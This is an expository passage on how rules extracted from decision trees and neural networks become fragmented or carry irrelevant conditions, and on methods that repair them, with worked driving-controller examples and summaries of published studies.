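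Other kinds of scaling can make a sign test trivial. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) scales numeric features to run from 0 to 1 and stores each category as a separate yes/no feature. The condition "x ≤ 0" is useful for a category, where it means the case does not belong to that category, but for a numeric feature it is true only at the minimum value.

### When the sign is not enough

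A sign test is the right description when the model's output depends only on which side of zero the input is on, as with steering in the driving example. Otherwise, it can discard information that the model uses. Poles leaning by one degree and eleven degrees have the same sign, but in the version of CartPole described above, the second is about to fail because the attempt ends at twelve degrees.

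*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study converted trained neural networks into ordered lists of rules and divided each feature into B ranges with roughly equal numbers of cases. With B = 2, each feature has a single cut point at its median, which in control tasks is often close to zero. On Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-part arm, four of the six cut points in one resulting list are within 0.15 of zero.

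On Acrobot, knowing little more than the signs was enough. Lists with B = 2 had about 12 rules and scored −87.2, compared with −84.3 for the networks. On CartPole, the B = 2 lists had nine rules for pushing the cart towards the side the pole is tipping. They agreed with the network in about 90% of held-out cases but scored only about 210, compared with 490 for the networks. With B = 3 and about 34 rules, the score rose to 473. Garrido-Merchán attributes the low score to coarse thresholds, whose errors build up over a long attempt.

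This is good evidence that one cut per feature can be too crude, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sign tests. The cut points are medians, and going from two ranges to three changes both the number of cuts and their position. The scores also measure how well the rules perform the task, not whether they contain irrelevant conditions.

Cutting at zero can also separate nearly identical cases. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* that cutting at the median puts similar cases in different categories if many cases lie close to it. CartPole has the same problem at zero, because each of its four measurements starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. Four sign tests would sort these nearly identical starting positions into 16 groups. In the driving tree, two cars travelling at 25 with offsets of −0.01 and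 0.01 brake for the same reason but get different rules.

Terra and colleagues instead choose cut points by training a small decision tree on each feature separately. This puts the cut points where the output changes most, but it may not improve the final rules. When Garrido-Merchán replaced quantile cut points with ones chosen in a similar way, the average score rose by 19 points on Acrobot and fell by 48 on CartPole.

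Some conditions are symmetric around zero. Suppose a car sounds a warning whenever |x| > 1, where x is its position relative to the centre of the lane. If it warns in 300 of 1,000 cases, half of them on each side, the rule "x > 0, so warn" has a precision of 30%, the same as the base rate, so the sign of x alone doesn't help predict a warning. Thresholds at −1 and 1 work, but unless |x| is available as a feature, they need two rules, "x < −1" and "x > 1", each with half the coverage of the original. If a tree has already split at zero for some other reason, the region between −1 and 1, where the car doesn't warn, is also split in two.

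### Diagonal boundaries become staircases

A threshold on one feature always produces a boundary parallel to an axis. Many models combine features, so their boundaries are slanted. For example, a controller might brake whenever the car's speed v, in metres per second, exceeds its distance d from the car ahead, in metres. The condition "v > d" describes this exactly, but rules that test one feature at a time can only approximate the slanted line with steps.

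Suppose v and d are independent and spread evenly over the same range, and we cut both into B equal parts at the same points. The rules "v > t and d ≤ t, so brake", one for each cut point t, are always right. Together they miss the braking cases in the B squares on the diagonal, which are 1/(2B) of all cases. With 10 parts, we need 9 rules and miss 5% of all cases. To miss only 2.5%, we need 20 parts and 19 rules.

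These rules fragment "v > d" even though they have no irrelevant conditions. Deleting either condition from one of them lowers its precision. The fragmentation comes from the kind of condition we allow, whereas in the driving tree it came from the order of the splits. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues allow conditions on weighted sums of several features and illustrate how a tree can then follow a curved boundary with far fewer splits.

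More features make the staircase much larger. Garrido-Merchán considered a slanted boundary and evenly spread cases with d features, and proved that the error of the best rules on a grid shrinks no faster than 1/B, while the number of grid cells the boundary crosses grows like B^(d−1). Halving the error therefore requires about twice as many boundary cells with two features and about eight times as many with four. Simulations with two, three and four features closely matched both rates. However, a single rule can cover several cells, so the number of rules may grow more slowly.

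Garrido-Merchán's other experiments show how much the choice of features matters. In DoorKey, an agent on a grid has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The same algorithm learned trees from two descriptions of the task, one using relations, such as whether the agent was facing the key, and the other using the row and column of each object. The median tree had 17 leaves with relations and 359 with coordinates. A relation such as "next to the key" depends on the difference between two positions, so a tree that tests one coordinate at a time needs separate branches for different positions. The coordinate trees also performed much worse, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.97 for the relational trees, so the difference in size doesn't measure fragmentation alone.

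### Grids multiply the pieces

Some methods divide every feature into ranges before they look for rules. If each rule has to specify a range for every feature, it will include conditions on irrelevant features. Cutting the driving data at x = 0 and v = 20 gives the same four rules as the tree. Adding the temperature inside the car, split into two ranges, gives eight rules, four of them about braking. A greedy tree would normally ignore temperature because splitting on it doesn't reduce impurity.

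A grid with d features and B ranges per feature has B^d cells. Four ranges per feature, as in Liu's study, give 4⁴ = 256 cells on CartPole and 4⁶ = 4,096 on Acrobot. Large grids can also be slow to process. Terra and colleagues note that an earlier method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, simplifies its conditions with an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

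Garrido-Merchán's program builds rules from a few conditions at a time and favours those with high coverage and precision, so it can cover many cells with one rule instead of writing a rule for each. The number of rules still grew considerably between B = 2 and B = 12.

| Task | Features | Most cells possible, B = 2 → 12 | Approximate number of rules, B = 2 → 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 16 → 20,736 | 9 → 120 |
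| Acrobot | 6 | 64 → 3.0 million | 12 → 85 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 256 → 430 million | 20 → 300 |

The additional rules also made the lists more faithful, so not all of this growth is fragmentation. On CartPole and Acrobot, fidelity was above 95% by B = 8. On LunarLander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land softly, fidelity levelled off near 78% even with about 300 rules. The study doesn't report how many of the additional rules were needed for the gain in fidelity and how many only divided existing rules.

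A finer grid can also make the rules worse. Suppose we keep the cut at x = 0 in the driving data and divide speed into groups of equal size. With four groups, the fastest contains 250 decisions, of which 200 end in braking, so predicting "brake" for the whole group causes 50 errors. With five groups, the fastest contains exactly the 200 braking decisions, so there are no errors. With six, the fastest contains only 167 of them, and the other 33 fall into a group where most decisions are turns. Garrido-Merchán also found that scores dipped at four ranges on CartPole and three on Acrobot, and attributes the dips to cut points that happened to fit the decision boundary badly.

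## Repairing fragmented rules

Deleting each of a rule's conditions in turn and counting again tests whether any of them is irrelevant. The shorter rule usually covers more cases, and its precision on the added cases shows whether the condition was needed. The table shows this test for two rules from the driving tree that splits on lane offset first.

| Rule | Deleted condition | Coverage | Precision | Precision on the added cases |
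|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 and v > 20, so brake | x ≤ 0 | 10% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 100% |
| x ≤ 0 and v > 20, so brake | v > 20 | 10% → 50% | 100% → 20% | 0% |
| x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer right | x ≤ 0 | 40% → 80% | 100% → 50% | 0% |
| x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer right | v ≤ 20 | 40% → 50% | 100% → 80% | 0% |

Only the first deletion is harmless. The last column matters because a broad rule's overall precision can stay high despite a small group of errors. Suppose most of the records came from a car park, and deleting "v ≤ 20" from the steering rule added only four fast decisions to its 400 slow ones. Precision would fall to 99%, still above a 95% minimum, but the rule would be wrong in all four new cases.

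If deleting a condition doesn't change a rule's coverage, the records can't show whether the condition matters. For example, the defective controller steers right when the car reverses at high speed, and one rule for it is "v > 20 and the car is in a forward gear, so brake". No recorded car reverses that fast, so deleting the gear condition adds no cases and leaves precision at 100%. The condition still matters, but only running the controller on new cases would reveal that.

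Conditions can also be redundant with each other. If a rule tests both the speedometer and the GPS speed, either condition can be deleted, but not both. It is therefore safest to delete one condition at a time and repeat the counts after each deletion.

Another sign of fragmentation is a pair of rules that have the same output and differ only in which side of one threshold they cover, such as "x ≤ 0 and v > 20" and "x > 0 and v > 20". Merging them into "v > 20" loses nothing, because together they cover exactly those cases. Repeated merging turns the eight braking rules produced by three sign tests into four, then two, then one. The merging has to happen before any filter on coverage, because the filter might delete the fragments.

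Merging rules in pairs requires their other conditions to match exactly, and they often don't. If the tree learned slightly different speed thresholds on the two sides, the rules might be "x ≤ 0 and v > 20.2" and "x > 0 and v > 19.8". Deleting the condition on x still works for the records in that example. The resulting rules, "v > 20.2" and "v > 19.8", are always right on those records, and the second makes the first unnecessary.

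### One tree for each output

Preventing fragmentation can be easier than repairing it. One way is to train a separate tree for each output to predict only whether the model gives that output. For the braking tree, 20% of the decisions end in braking, so Gini impurity starts at 0.32. Splitting on lane offset at x = 0 leaves it at 0.32, because braking is equally common on both sides, while splitting on speed at v = 20 reduces it to 0. The tree therefore stops after splitting on speed and never tests lane offset.

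The tree for "steer right or not" needs both features. It splits first at x = 0, which lowers impurity by 0.32, compared with 0.08 for v = 20, and then splits the cases with x ≤ 0 at v = 20. Its rule for steering right is "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20". The tree for steering left gives the mirror-image rule, so the three trees produce three precise rules with no irrelevant conditions. Separate trees help most with rare outputs; in the earlier example with eight steering actions, a tree for braking alone would keep the rare braking rule whole.

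The separate trees may give conflicting answers for a new case, or none of them may cover it, so the combined rules need the usual checks for conflicts and gaps. This repair also doesn't reduce fragmentation within a single output. For example, the earlier model that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both "yes", or if features 3 and 4 are both "yes", has only two outputs, but any tree for it still repeats a rule.

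*Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) takes a related approach to problems with two outputs. It builds several small trees and applies them in sequence. When one gives a positive answer, the program stops and reports only the path through that tree. This shortened explanations of positive answers by over 40.8% compared with a standard tree. The explanation can leave out the earlier trees' negative answers because a positive answer from any of them would also have made the final answer positive. Explanations of negative answers aren't shortened this way, because a negative answer depends on every tree in the sequence.

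### Better features and cut points

Some fragmentation disappears if the learning program has the right feature. With |x| as a feature, one rule replaces the two that describe when the car sounds a warning. With v − d as a feature, one rule replaces the staircase of rules for braking when speed exceeds the distance ahead. But someone has to think of these features first, and adding dozens of them gives the search more chances to find a rule that fits by luck.

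New kinds of condition can also repair fragmented rules. *BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) describes an existing program, BoolXAI, whose rules can include conditions such as "at least three of these five are true". A decision tree needs 19 splits to express that condition, and ten of its leaves give a positive answer, each with its own rule. Deleting irrelevant conditions would still leave ten different rules, one for each way of choosing three features from five, so combining them requires a broader kind of condition.

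The choice of cut points matters too. Terra and colleagues compared their tree-based cut points, chosen by Gini impurity, with cuts at the median. They used two ranges per feature and described programs for four tasks: CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), and tilting mobile phone antennas. The table gives averages over several other settings.

| Task | Fidelity, Gini / median | States that no rule covers, Gini / median | Number of rules, Gini / median |
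|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 74% / 72% | 2.1% / 1.2% | 11.0 / 16.1 |
| LunarLander | 49% / 34% | 6.8% / 27.6% | 24.4 / 24.5 |
| MountainCar | 82% / 68% | 0.0% / 3.0% | 7.9 / 7.3 |
| Antenna tilt | 78% / 67% | 2.2% / 3.9% | 16.0 / 19.7 |

The Gini-based cut points gave higher fidelity on every task, by 11 to 15 percentage points on all but CartPole. They did not consistently reduce the number of rules or improve the rules' performance on the task. On CartPole, the rules with Gini-based cuts earned about 15% of the best reward recorded in the experiment, compared with 20% for those with median cuts. Terra and colleagues calculated fidelity on the same recorded decisions they used to build the rules, so fidelity on new decisions could be lower.

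Rules can include irrelevant conditions even when the cut points are good. In the driving example, x = 0 and v = 20 are good cut points when each feature is considered alone. Terra and colleagues group the cases for each action into clusters and keep a condition if it holds for all the frequent cases in a cluster. If the 200 braking decisions stay in one cluster, x has different signs among them, so the rule is just "v is high". If the clustering separates them by lane offset, there are two rules, and each tests the sign of x again.

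Cut points can also be hard to read. Cheng and colleagues' BoolXLLM uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to suggest thresholds based on the features' names, descriptions and units. On data about a bank's telephone marketing, it replaced "duration > 393" with "duration > 400", where duration is the length of the last call in seconds. Cheng and colleagues report no loss of predictive power. They tested one dataset and did not ask readers whether the new thresholds helped.

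Rounding a threshold makes a rule easier to remember but doesn't remove irrelevant conditions. If the rule explains a model, the rounded threshold also has to stay close to the model's own. For the driving controller, a language model might suggest 30 because it is a familiar speed limit. The rule "v > 30, so brake" would be precise but would miss every braking decision between 20 and 30. Measuring precision and coverage again after rounding would reveal the lost coverage.

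### Trees trained to use fewer features

A tree-learning algorithm can also favor rules that mention few features. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) defines the explanation size of a leaf as the number of different features tested on the path to it. Several tests of the same feature count once, since a reader can combine them into a single range.

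They compare two trees of the same size and similar accuracy on a dataset called Sensorless. The largest leaf of the tree built by CART, a standard greedy algorithm, has a rule that limits three features. The corresponding leaf of their own tree has a rule that limits only one, "D11 is between −0.01 and 0.03". Both leaves predict the same class and cover about 11,500 training cases.

Reusing the same features might be expected to make a tree much deeper. Souza and colleagues proved that the cost is limited. For any set of n training cases that a tree can classify perfectly, some tree has the smallest possible maximum explanation size and a depth of at most

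2 × (the smallest possible depth) + log₂ n.

The proof starts with a tree that splits on every value of a feature at once, so no path tests the same feature twice. It then replaces each split with a series of threshold tests on that feature, arranged so that large groups of cases go through only a few tests. These replacements make the tree deeper but add no new features.

Finding the best such tree would take too long, so their experiments used a simpler method. Acharya, in a summary of the paper under the same title, explains that the method multiplies a split's impurity by a factor slightly below 1 if the path already uses that feature. Lower impurity is better, so this favours features already on the path. With a factor of 0.97 on 20 datasets, the average explanation size was 2.93, compared with 3.97 for CART, and accuracy was almost the same (82.3% and 82.2%).

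This adjustment would not repair the driving tree. At the first split, no feature is on the path yet, so the factor has no effect and the split at x = 0 still has the lower impurity. Each side then has to test speed, so all four rules use two features. Starting with speed would reduce the average explanation size from 2 to 1.8, because the 200 braking decisions would need only one feature.

Explanation size counts every feature on the path, including those the prediction doesn't need. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) notes that a complete path is not always a minimal explanation. Even a tree trained to produce short rules may therefore need repair afterwards.

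### Adjusting and merging finished rules

Kliegr (2017), in *QCBA*, repairs rules that another program has learned from features already divided into ranges. The method takes each rule through four steps:

1. Move its boundaries to values that occur in the data, without changing which cases it covers.
2. Delete conditions as long as precision doesn't fall.
3. Trim the edges of each range where the rule covers only cases it gets wrong.
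4. Extend each range outwards, one recorded value at a time, as long as precision doesn't fall.

In the driving data, a rule for the fastest of six equal speed groups covers only 167 of the 200 braking decisions. The fourth step lowers the rule's minimum speed until the rule covers all 200, then stops because the decision at the next lower speed is a turn.

The method can also keep extending a rule after a small drop in precision. In one of Kliegr's examples, the first extension of a rule about humidity added one correct case and one error, which lowered precision from its initial 75%. The next extension added two correct cases and brought precision back to 75%, so the method kept the wider range.

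After widening the rules, QCBA removes any rule that correctly covers no cases beyond those that stronger rules already cover. For the driving tree, the second step deletes the sign test from both braking rules. The two rules are then identical, so QCBA removes one of them.

Kliegr tested QCBA on 22 datasets, starting with rule lists from CBA, an older rule learning program. The average number of rules fell from 84 to 66 and the average number of conditions per rule from 3.4 to 2.8, while accuracy stayed at 81%. The entire drop in conditions per rule came from deleting conditions. Adjusting the ranges did not change average accuracy, although it may have helped make some rules unnecessary. On average, the full set of repairs took about 16 times as long as learning the original rules, mostly because of the fourth step.

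An optional final step removes rules that predict the same output as the fallback, if the fallback would handle their cases correctly. This reduced the average number of rules to 48 and accuracy to 80%. The removal does little harm to a classifier, but it reduces an explanation's coverage because the reader no longer has a rule for those cases.

Moving thresholds can also require a choice between higher fidelity and fewer conflicting rules. Terra and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting their thresholds after generating rules. The first, meant to reduce contradictory rules (those with identical conditions but different actions), lowered their average number across tasks from 0.60 to 0.35 without changing F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The second, meant to raise F1, increased it from 75.1 to 76.2, but the number of contradictory rules rose to 0.80.

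Ensembles need more merging than single trees. If ten trees each split speed at a slightly different value near 20, they create nine thin slices between the lowest and highest thresholds. DefragTrees looks for a few larger regions that give nearly the same predictions as the many small ones. The larger regions can still take many conditions to describe, as they did in the comparison by Antony and colleagues. Merging reduces the number of rules, but a separate step has to remove unnecessary conditions from them.

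### Three ways to decide what to delete

In July 2026, Hong and colleagues compared several procedures for deleting conditions from finished trees. The procedures differ in what they require to stay the same.

Quinlan's 1987 procedure uses the training data to decide which conditions to delete from a rule. In the version that Hong and colleagues tested, it deletes conditions one at a time. It deletes a condition if doing so doesn't lower the rule's precision, or if Fisher's exact test gives too little evidence that the condition matters. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and the procedure keeps a condition only if this probability is below 1%.

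That standard is hard for a small rule to meet. Suppose a rule correctly classifies all three training cases it covers, and deleting a condition would add three cases that it gets wrong. A separation this clean would occur by chance 5% of the time, so the procedure deletes the condition and precision falls from 100% to 50%.

The exact test of Izza and colleagues checks the tree itself rather than the data. A condition is redundant if the remaining conditions still contradict every path to a different output. Take the driving rule "x ≤ 0 and v > 20, so brake". The paths to other outputs are "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20" and "x > 0 and v ≤ 20". The condition "v > 20" contradicts both paths on its own, so "x ≤ 0" is redundant. The condition "x ≤ 0" does not contradict the first path, so "v > 20" has to stay. The same check keeps both conditions in the steering rules.

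This test is fast, works with any number of outputs, and guarantees that the shorter rules give the same output as the tree wherever they apply. Redundant conditions are common. In some of the trees that Izza and colleagues examined in 2020, up to 98% of all possible inputs followed a path with a redundant condition. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also found redundant conditions in textbook trees, and proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without any (*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, 2022).

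The guarantee applies to the tree, which may differ slightly from the model it describes. Suppose again that the two braking rules have thresholds of 20.2 for x ≤ 0 and 19.8 for x > 0. The test can delete "x ≤ 0" from the first rule but not "x > 0" from the second, because the tree steers right at a speed of 20 when x ≤ 0. A small error in the thresholds therefore keeps "x > 0" in the rule. The test also considers every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, so it may keep a condition that never matters in practice.

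Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, relax the requirement by looking for the smallest set of conditions whose precision is at least a chosen level δ. If δ is below 100% and few cases fall between 19.8 and 20.2, the second rule could lose its sign test as well.

Hong and colleagues' own method uses both the tree and the training data. It treats each rule as follows:

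1. Check whether each split on the path made the rule's output more or less common. Conditions that made it less common are candidates for deletion.
2. Protect any candidate inside a branch whose leaves all predict the same output.
3. Delete all the remaining candidates if this changes the rule's precision by no more than a tolerance ε, in either direction.
4. Otherwise, try the candidates one at a time, starting nearest the leaf, and make each deletion that keeps precision within ε of its original value.

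### The results on eight datasets

Hong and colleagues tested the procedures on eight two-class datasets. They divided each dataset into training and test cases in 30 ways and used trees with a maximum depth of six. The table shows the averages for trees built by CART.

| | Quinlan's procedure | Exact test | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules shortened | 98% | 40% | 71% |
| Share of all conditions deleted | 64% | 11% | 27% |
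| Test cases in conflict | 55% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | +1.0 | 0 | +0.6 |

Quinlan's procedure removed the most conditions, but over half of the test cases then satisfied rules with different outputs. On a heart disease dataset, every test case did. Accuracy still rose slightly, because when rules conflicted, Hong and colleagues used the one with the highest training precision. A classifier can resolve conflicts this way, but a person who reads only one of the rules may get the wrong answer.

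The comparison is somewhat unfair to Quinlan, whose original method also refined the rule set after shortening the rules. Hong and colleagues kept one rule per leaf and did not remove duplicate or unnecessary rules. A selection step might have removed some of the conflicts.

The comparison also favours the new method because of how ε was set. Hong and colleagues chose ε separately for each dataset, from values between 0 and 0.20, to delete as many conditions as possible while keeping average conflict at or below 5% and average accuracy no lower than before. The low conflict rate and the gain in accuracy therefore result partly from how they chose ε. The other procedures had no setting tuned in this way. A fairer test would choose ε on one set of cases and measure conflict on another.

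The results were similar for trees built by a program that optimizes the whole tree. The exact test shortened 33% of those rules and the new method shortened 73%, which supports the earlier point that a better search doesn't eliminate irrelevant conditions.

### The three procedures on the driving tree

The new method is defined only for two classes, so to apply it to the driving tree we must treat both kinds of steering as "do not brake". If we keep the tree's shape, with lane offset first and speed second, the sign test is irrelevant in all four rules.

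| Procedure | Rules for braking | Rules for not braking |
|---|---|---|
| Quinlan's procedure | v > 20 (twice) | v ≤ 20 (twice) |
| Exact test | v > 20 (twice) | v ≤ 20 (twice) |
| New method | x ≤ 0 and v > 20; x > 0 and v > 20 | x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20; x > 0 and v ≤ 20 |

Quinlan's procedure deletes the condition on the sign of x because precision stays at 100% without it, and the exact test deletes it because the speed condition alone contradicts every path to the other output. The new method keeps it because braking makes up 20% of decisions both before the split at x = 0 and on each side afterwards. Hong and colleagues call such a split neutral, and under their definitions its conditions are never candidates for deletion. The method therefore misses the clearest kind of irrelevant condition, one that doesn't affect how common the output is.

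An exact tie is unlikely in real data. Suppose 105 of the 500 decisions with x ≤ 0 end in braking, and 95 of the 500 with x > 0. The condition "x > 0" makes braking slightly less common, so it becomes a candidate for deletion, and the method deletes it because precision doesn't change. The condition "x ≤ 0" makes braking slightly more common, so it stays. The result is one broad rule, "v > 20, so brake", and one unnecessary rule, "x ≤ 0 and v > 20, so brake". The repair would be complete if the method also removed any rule covered by a broader one with the same output and equal precision.

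Hong and colleagues also propose a stricter method that deletes a condition only if the other side of its split is a leaf with the same output. It shortened 30% of the CART rules and, like the exact test, caused no conflicts. It would not remove the sign test either, because both sides of the split at x = 0 lead to further tests.

### Deletions that hide a less reliable group

A condition that doesn't change the prediction can still affect how reliable it is. Suppose a surrogate tree for a different controller predicts braking above a speed of 20, then splits those cases by whether the headlights are on. The controller brakes in all 150 fast cases with the headlights off, but in only 35 of the 50 with them on. Both leaves predict "brake", so the exact test deletes the headlight condition from both rules. The merged rule, "v > 20, so brake", has a precision of 185/200, or 92.5%. A passenger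 at night who saw only this rule would not know that its precision is just 70% with the headlights on.

A test that checks only for a fall in precision would allow "headlights on" to be deleted from the weaker rule, because the deletion raises the rule's precision from 70% to 92.5%. That increase comes entirely from adding easier cases.

Hong and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. It limits both increases and decreases in precision, and its second step protects conditions that separate leaves with the same output but different reliability. Here, "headlights on" makes braking less common, but both leaves predict braking, so the condition stays. "Headlights off" makes braking more common, so it was never a candidate for removal. The reader therefore sees two rules, with precisions of 100% and 70%.

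This protection applies however small the difference in reliability is, even though a leaf with four cases may have a lower precision only by chance. Izza and colleagues emphasize the opposite danger, that unnecessary conditions in a medical explanation could keep a doctor from focusing on the symptoms crucial for the diagnosis.

The purpose of the rules can help decide between these concerns. If the reader only wants to know what the tree predicts, the headlight condition is irrelevant. If the reader wants to predict the controller with 95% precision, the rule for "headlights on" should be discarded first. This leaves "v > 20 and headlights off, so brake". Deleting the headlight condition from that rule would add 50 cases with only 70% precision, so the condition stays. In the original driving tree, the same procedure deletes the sign test, because the controller brakes in every added case.

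## Writing rules about neurons and learned features

The rules so far test things that a person can read, such as a car's speed or an applicant's credit score. This works badly for images, because a condition on a single pixel means almost nothing. Some researchers therefore write rules about the neurons in a neural network. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each input.

Suppose a neural network drives the car, and one of its neurons, neuron 7, responds to speed. The rule "neuron 7 is above 0.5, so the car is going fast" predicts a human concept from an activation. An engineer could use it to check whether the network's internal state reflects the car's speed. The rule "v > 20, so neuron 7 is active" predicts an activation from a readable condition, so it could help her find out what neuron 7 responds to.

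Both kinds of rule can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from learned features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, whereas a neuron often responds to several.

### From neurons to concepts

Gopinath and colleagues introduced Feature-Guided Analysis (FGA) in 2023 to find rules that lead from neurons to concepts. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

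1. Choose a concept, such as "the image shows a 1", and label each image by whether it has the concept.
2. Run the network on the images and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the activations.
4. Find the tree's pure leaves, in which all the training images have the same label, and turn each path to one of them into a rule.
5. Keep the rule that captures the most training images with the concept.

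Each concept gets its own tree, as each output did in the repaired driving example, but that tree can still fragment the concept's rules.

In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated the study on new data because they could not get the original code or networks. They used handwritten digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma. The table compares their averages with those from the original study, which used images of runways and roads.

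| | Digits | Lymphoma | Runways (original) | Roads (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test precision | 99.6% | 99.4% | 76.6% | 74.3% |
| Test recall | 60.3% | 46.1% | 61.9% | 32.1% |
| Conditions per rule | 23.4 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 18.1 |

All of these rules were 100% precise on the training images, because FGA uses only pure leaves. When a leaf is small, this is weak evidence that its rule will be precise on new images. Only five training images satisfied a runway rule meant to detect the absence of skid marks, and its precision on the test images was 0%. The digit rules had far more data, with about 6,000 training images of each digit.

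The high precision in the replication also has less impressive causes. Formica and colleagues kept only lymphoma images that a network had classified with a score above 95%, which removed the difficult cases. For six of the ten digits, the rule begins with a test on a neuron that appears to be the network's final score for that digit. A rule like "the score for 3 is above 7, and so on, so the image shows a 3" is precise because the network is accurate, but it reveals little about how the network recognises a 3.

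Recall depended heavily on the network. Across three networks that classify digits, average precision stayed between 99.5% and 99.9%, while average recall ranged from 60% to 82%. For the concept "contains a straight line" (a 1, 4 or 7), recall was 29% in one network and 90% in another. Retraining one design on different parts of the data gave average recall from 75% to 85%. Low recall may therefore reflect how a particular network represents a concept, and a better search for rules might not raise it much.

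### One threshold, two rules

Keeping only one rule per concept leaves many images unexplained. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) joins several rules from the same tree with OR. Its example is a small tree that first checks whether neuron 31 is above 4.32. Of 7,203 images, 4,000 have the concept.

| Rule for "concept present" | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
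|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 31 ≤ 4.32 and neuron 45 ≤ 1.94 | 2,900 | 31 | 98.94% | 72.5% |
| Neuron 31 > 4.32 and neuron 39 ≤ 3.29 | 1,100 | 221 | 83.27% | 27.5% |
| Either rule | 4,000 | 252 | 94.07% | 100% |

No image can be on both sides of 4.32, so the combined recall is the sum of the two recalls. The combined precision is a weighted average of the two precisions.

The threshold of 4.32 on neuron 31 is, by itself, weak evidence that the network recognises the concept in two ways. If the concept were "the image shows a 7", for example, the two ways might be sevens with a crossbar and sevens without one. The tree chose 4.32 because it separated the training images well. It isn't the point where the neuron becomes active, which is zero for many kinds of neuron. The network's next layer adds up many activations with different weights, so the real boundary is probably slanted, and 4.32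 may be just one of the steps the tree uses to approximate it. Comparing the images on either side of the threshold would be a better test. If nearly all the crossed sevens were on one side, the split would correspond to something a person can see.

The division does show where the rules are less reliable. An image that satisfies the rule with neuron 45 almost certainly has the concept, while one in six images that satisfy the rule with neuron 39 does not. The combined precision of 94% hides this difference, as in the headlight example. Someone who needs 95% precision should keep only the rule with neuron 45, even though this loses more than a quarter of the images with the concept.

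This split produces one rule that is clearly more precise than the combination, so it is not fragmentation in the strict sense. Deleting the condition on neuron 31 and merging what is left would not repair the split, because the two rules would still test different neurons.

### The cost of additional rules

Formica and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which rules to combine and preferred the ten with the highest training recall. The table shows how this changed the average results for one digit network and two lymphoma networks.

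| | Digits | Lymphoma, network 1 | Lymphoma, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test recall, one rule → ten | 59.6% → 85.3% | 53.9% → 84.7% | 88.8% → 98.7% |
| Test precision, one rule → ten | 99.7% → 98.8% | 99.6% → 98.9% | 99.6% → 98.2% |

The paper calls the loss of precision on the digits negligible. The loss is small for the combined rules because the original rule still supplies most of the correct answers. The averages imply that the additional rules were right for about 97% of the images they added, an error rate roughly ten times that of the original rule.

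For one type of lymphoma, the additional rules did much worse. In network 2, they raised recall from 97.8% to 99.9% but lowered precision from 99.6% to 93.5%, so they were right for only about a quarter of the images they added. Training precision could not have revealed the problem, because it is perfect for every rule from a pure leaf. A simple safeguard would be to test each new rule on held-out images and leave out any that falls below the minimum precision.

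The combinations can also become very long. The single rules for digits had about 20 conditions on average, but the average rose to about 780 when Formica and colleagues kept adding rules until training recall passed 95%. Lymphoma network 2 reached a similar training recall with only 11 conditions. It is a modified version of network 1, which suggests that small changes to a network's design can make its concepts much easier to describe.

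Some of the 780 conditions are probably unnecessary, because the method copies every condition from a path in the tree and never deletes any. In the 2025 replication, for instance, the rule for the digit 1 requires one neuron to be above both 4.34 and 5.34. No one appears to have measured how much the repairs described in the previous section would shorten these rules.

### When features overlap

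Joining rules from one tree with OR always gives a precision between that of the best rule and that of the worst. Learned features can be active at the same time, and then the combination can be less precise than any of its parts. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, found an example in a program that plays a sorting game. The program must put objects of four shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket each shape belongs in, and the program must infer which rule applies from whether the game accepts its moves.

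Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the program's activations and looked for features that indicate the shape or bucket the program has chosen. For a concept such as "the program chose a circle", they kept every feature with a precision of at least τ. They then measured recall as the share of circle choices for which at least one of these features was active. Repeating this for values of τ from 30% to 98% produced a curve showing how much recall falls as the required precision rises.

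In the curves, recall for the bucket concepts stayed at almost 100% over the whole range. But the curves omit the precision of the combined features, which Tan and colleagues report separately for τ = 80%.

| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Four buckets | 100% | 51.3% |

Every feature in these combinations is at least 80% precise on its own. The combined precision is lower because the features' correct activations tend to overlap more than their false ones. Suppose two features are both active in the same 80 cases with the concept, and each is also active in 20 cases without it, with no overlap between those two sets of 20. Each feature is 80% precise, but the concept is present in only 80 of the 120 cases where at least one feature is active, or 67%. With ten such features, the figure is 80 out of 280, or 29%.

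Raising τ doesn't reliably solve this problem, since even a few errors per feature can add up over many features. Checking the cases each new feature adds is safer, as with the additional FGA rules. In the example, the second feature adds 20 cases and is wrong about all of them, so it should be left out.

### How a cut-off changes what a rule must describe

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) goes in the other direction, from readable inputs to learned features. It presents a neural network for tabular data. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations of the network's last hidden layer into features, and the network's prediction is a weighted sum of those features. The program Skope-rules then searches for a rule that describes the cases in which each feature is strongly active.

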